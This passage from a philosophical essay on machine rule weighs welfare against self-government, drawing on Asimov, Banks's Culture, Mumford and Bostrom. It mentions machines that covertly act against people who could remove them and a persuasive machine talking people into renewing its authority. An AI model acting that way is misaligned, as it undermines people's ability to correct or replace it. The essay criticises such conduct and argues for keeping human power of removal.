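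Calvin's answer is better than it first sounds, because a farmer ruined by the slump of the 1930s had no more say in it than he would have had under the Machines, and he was much hungrier. But a slump has no will, so nobody has to please it. People could also see the slump happening and respond, as the United States did when it began to insure bank deposits. An engineer cannot appeal against his demotion if he does not know that the Machines arranged it. The Machines do very little harm by Berlin's standard, since they interfere slightly with a few people, but they are worse than Torvald by Pettit's, because they act first against the people who might have removed them.

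### Banks's Culture and the charge that its citizens are pets

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, an attractive society ruled by machines. Its roughly thirty trillion people live in space without money, poverty or unwanted disease. Immensely intelligent machines called Minds run the starships and the Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds that can hold billions of people.

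Banks (1994) defended this society in his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*. Anyone may call a vote on any issue, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, can take part. A Mind or another machine usually carries out the decision. Nothing is compulsory, and the Culture has manners instead of laws. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment, and a "slap-drone" follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

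Critics say that the citizens are really pets, and Banks himself wrote that humans aboard starships have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", because a ship's Mind does not need them. He was describing only the ships, while most citizens live on Orbitals, and he also wrote that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests. Jacobs (2009), in a critical essay on the novels, observes that the Minds monitor every inhabitant to ensure contentment. Citizens can tell a Mind to stop monitoring their conversations, and it appears to do so, at least for a while, but they cannot check whether it has.

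The comparison with a Labrador is unfair in one respect, because people in the Culture can vote and form a separate society. The best evidence of their freedom is that, before the Culture's great war, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral and split off. This Peace faction still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, so it kept its own machines and could live as well as before. A person who leaves alone does so on much worse terms. Banks explained that such a person loses the Culture's technology, and that the Culture's agents supervise their arrival in a new civilisation and may interfere later.

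Banks argued that the Culture could exist only in space, where a self-sufficient habitat can break away and a government would struggle to force it back. Fresco planned a single connected system for the whole planet, so a dissatisfied city would have nowhere to go and no machinery of its own.

### Abundance as a bribe

Underhill's wife welcomes the humanoids because they are useful. The American historian and critic Lewis Mumford thought a whole society could surrender itself for the same reason. *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) contrasts small-scale tools, which a farmer or craftsman directs, with huge centrally directed systems, from the armies of workers who built the pyramids to the computers of Mumford's own time. The older systems relied on force, while modern ones follow the democratic principle that everyone should share in the goods, and in return people let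 them take over the rest of their lives.

Mumford called this bargain a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may have food, housing, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that only a few once enjoyed, provided they ask for nothing the system does not provide and take what it does provide, in the amounts that suit the system.

A resource-based economy could easily impose the first half of this condition without anyone intending it. If a man wanted a harpsichord and the automated factories didn't make them, in a market he could pay a craftsman. In Fresco's world he would have to build it himself or find a willing friend, and either would need timber, wire and a workshop from the system. If the system readily provided materials for purposes its planners never thought of, the bribe would do much less harm. Mumford exaggerated when he wrote that people who choose the system have no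 further choice, since millions of people who rely on supermarkets also grow vegetables. However, he called his essay a warning, not a prediction.

He also anticipated the claim that "no one" makes the decisions. He wrote that authority in the new systems lies in the system itself, which traps even its managers and leaves citizens with nobody to confront. He wanted to cut such systems back until they left room for human alternatives, even if that meant fewer goods, because "life cannot be delegated".

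Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), asks how much of life people would still have reason to live for themselves if everything went well. He imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Chace's review explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work and people enjoy their leisure, and deep redundancy, in which many leisure activities lose their point as well. Few people would go to the gym, for example, if a pill made them equally fit. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* points out that even parenting is in doubt. If an AI nanny would raise a child better, a father who insists on doing it himself seems to put his own satisfaction ahead of the child's good.

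The point of some activities depends on who does them. A machine can fly a climber to the summit, but then she has not climbed the mountain. Self-government is partly like this. A machine might pick a better site for a hospital than the residents would, but then the residents have not chosen it. Even in Bostrom's solved world, people would therefore have a reason to govern themselves, as long as their decisions had real effects. If a machine quietly corrected every bad vote, politics would only be a pastime. Banks thought that people hate feeling useless almost as much as they hate feeling exploited, and most humans in the Culture can feel useful only indirectly, through the few who help other civilisations.

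### Leaving, removing and reserving

People might keep their freedom under a machine ruler if they had a right to leave. Nora leaves her husband Torvald at the end of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, but she has very little money and goes without her children, so the right to leave had done little to make her his equal. A right to leave a machine ruler would be of little use unless it included a place with its own water, power and machines. It would protect the people who left better than those who stayed, because a machine that does not need its subjects loses nothing when some of them go.

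A power to remove the ruler would protect everyone. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so the army runs out of money unless elected representatives renew its funding. A machine's authority could expire in the same way, provided people controlled its electricity and could immediately run the waterworks without it. Even then, a machine that was vastly better than people at argument might persuade them to renew its authority every time. This safeguard therefore works only for machines whose arguments people can judge, which is a reason not to put a more capable one in charge.

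People could also reserve some areas for themselves, such as criminal punishment, the upbringing of children, and the rules that govern the machine. Any such boundary needs people outside the machine who can enforce it. Sledge's reserved area covered only himself, and the humanoids stopped respecting it when he needed it. How broadly the machine's job is worded also matters. A machine that has to guard people from harm has a reason to enter every part of life, because driving, sport and research all hurt somebody, while one that has to run the waterworks has no such reason. Fresco gave his system an equally broad mission, everyone's well-being.

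### Whether welfare matters more than self-rule

Some people would gladly give up self-rule. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that life in a world of companies run by superintelligent machines would be similar but better, with cheaper goods and more leisure. There is also a serious moral argument for accepting machine rule. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If a machine ruler would end malaria and nothing else would, a comfortable philosopher who refused it for the sake of non-domination would be letting other people's children die for his principles. Many people also live under dictators already, so they would only be exchanging a bad ruler for a good one.

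But the Edge essay expects the machines to cater to people "at least for a while", and a rough calculation shows how much depends on those words. Suppose that life under the machine is worth 100 points a year and life under human government is worth 60. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance that the machine's goals go wrong for good, after which life is worth nothing. If nobody can remove it, its expected value over a century is

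$$100 \times (0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{100}) \approx 6{,}280,$$

which is slightly more than the 6,000 that human government would provide. Over two centuries the machine is worth about 8,570 and human government 12,000. Someone who cared only about welfare, and who included her great-grandchildren's, would turn the machine down.

Suppose that people can replace a machine that has gone wrong, and lose only one year's welfare each time. Welfare then averages 99 points a year, or 19,800 over two centuries. If in one year out of ten they wrongly dismissed a good machine and governed themselves until the next year, the average would still be about 95. On these figures, people who care only about welfare have a strong reason to keep the power to replace the machine, which Pettit wants them to have for the sake of freedom. But the calculation assumes that they can tell when the machine has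 gone wrong, which Byerley could not do even with all the Machines' figures.
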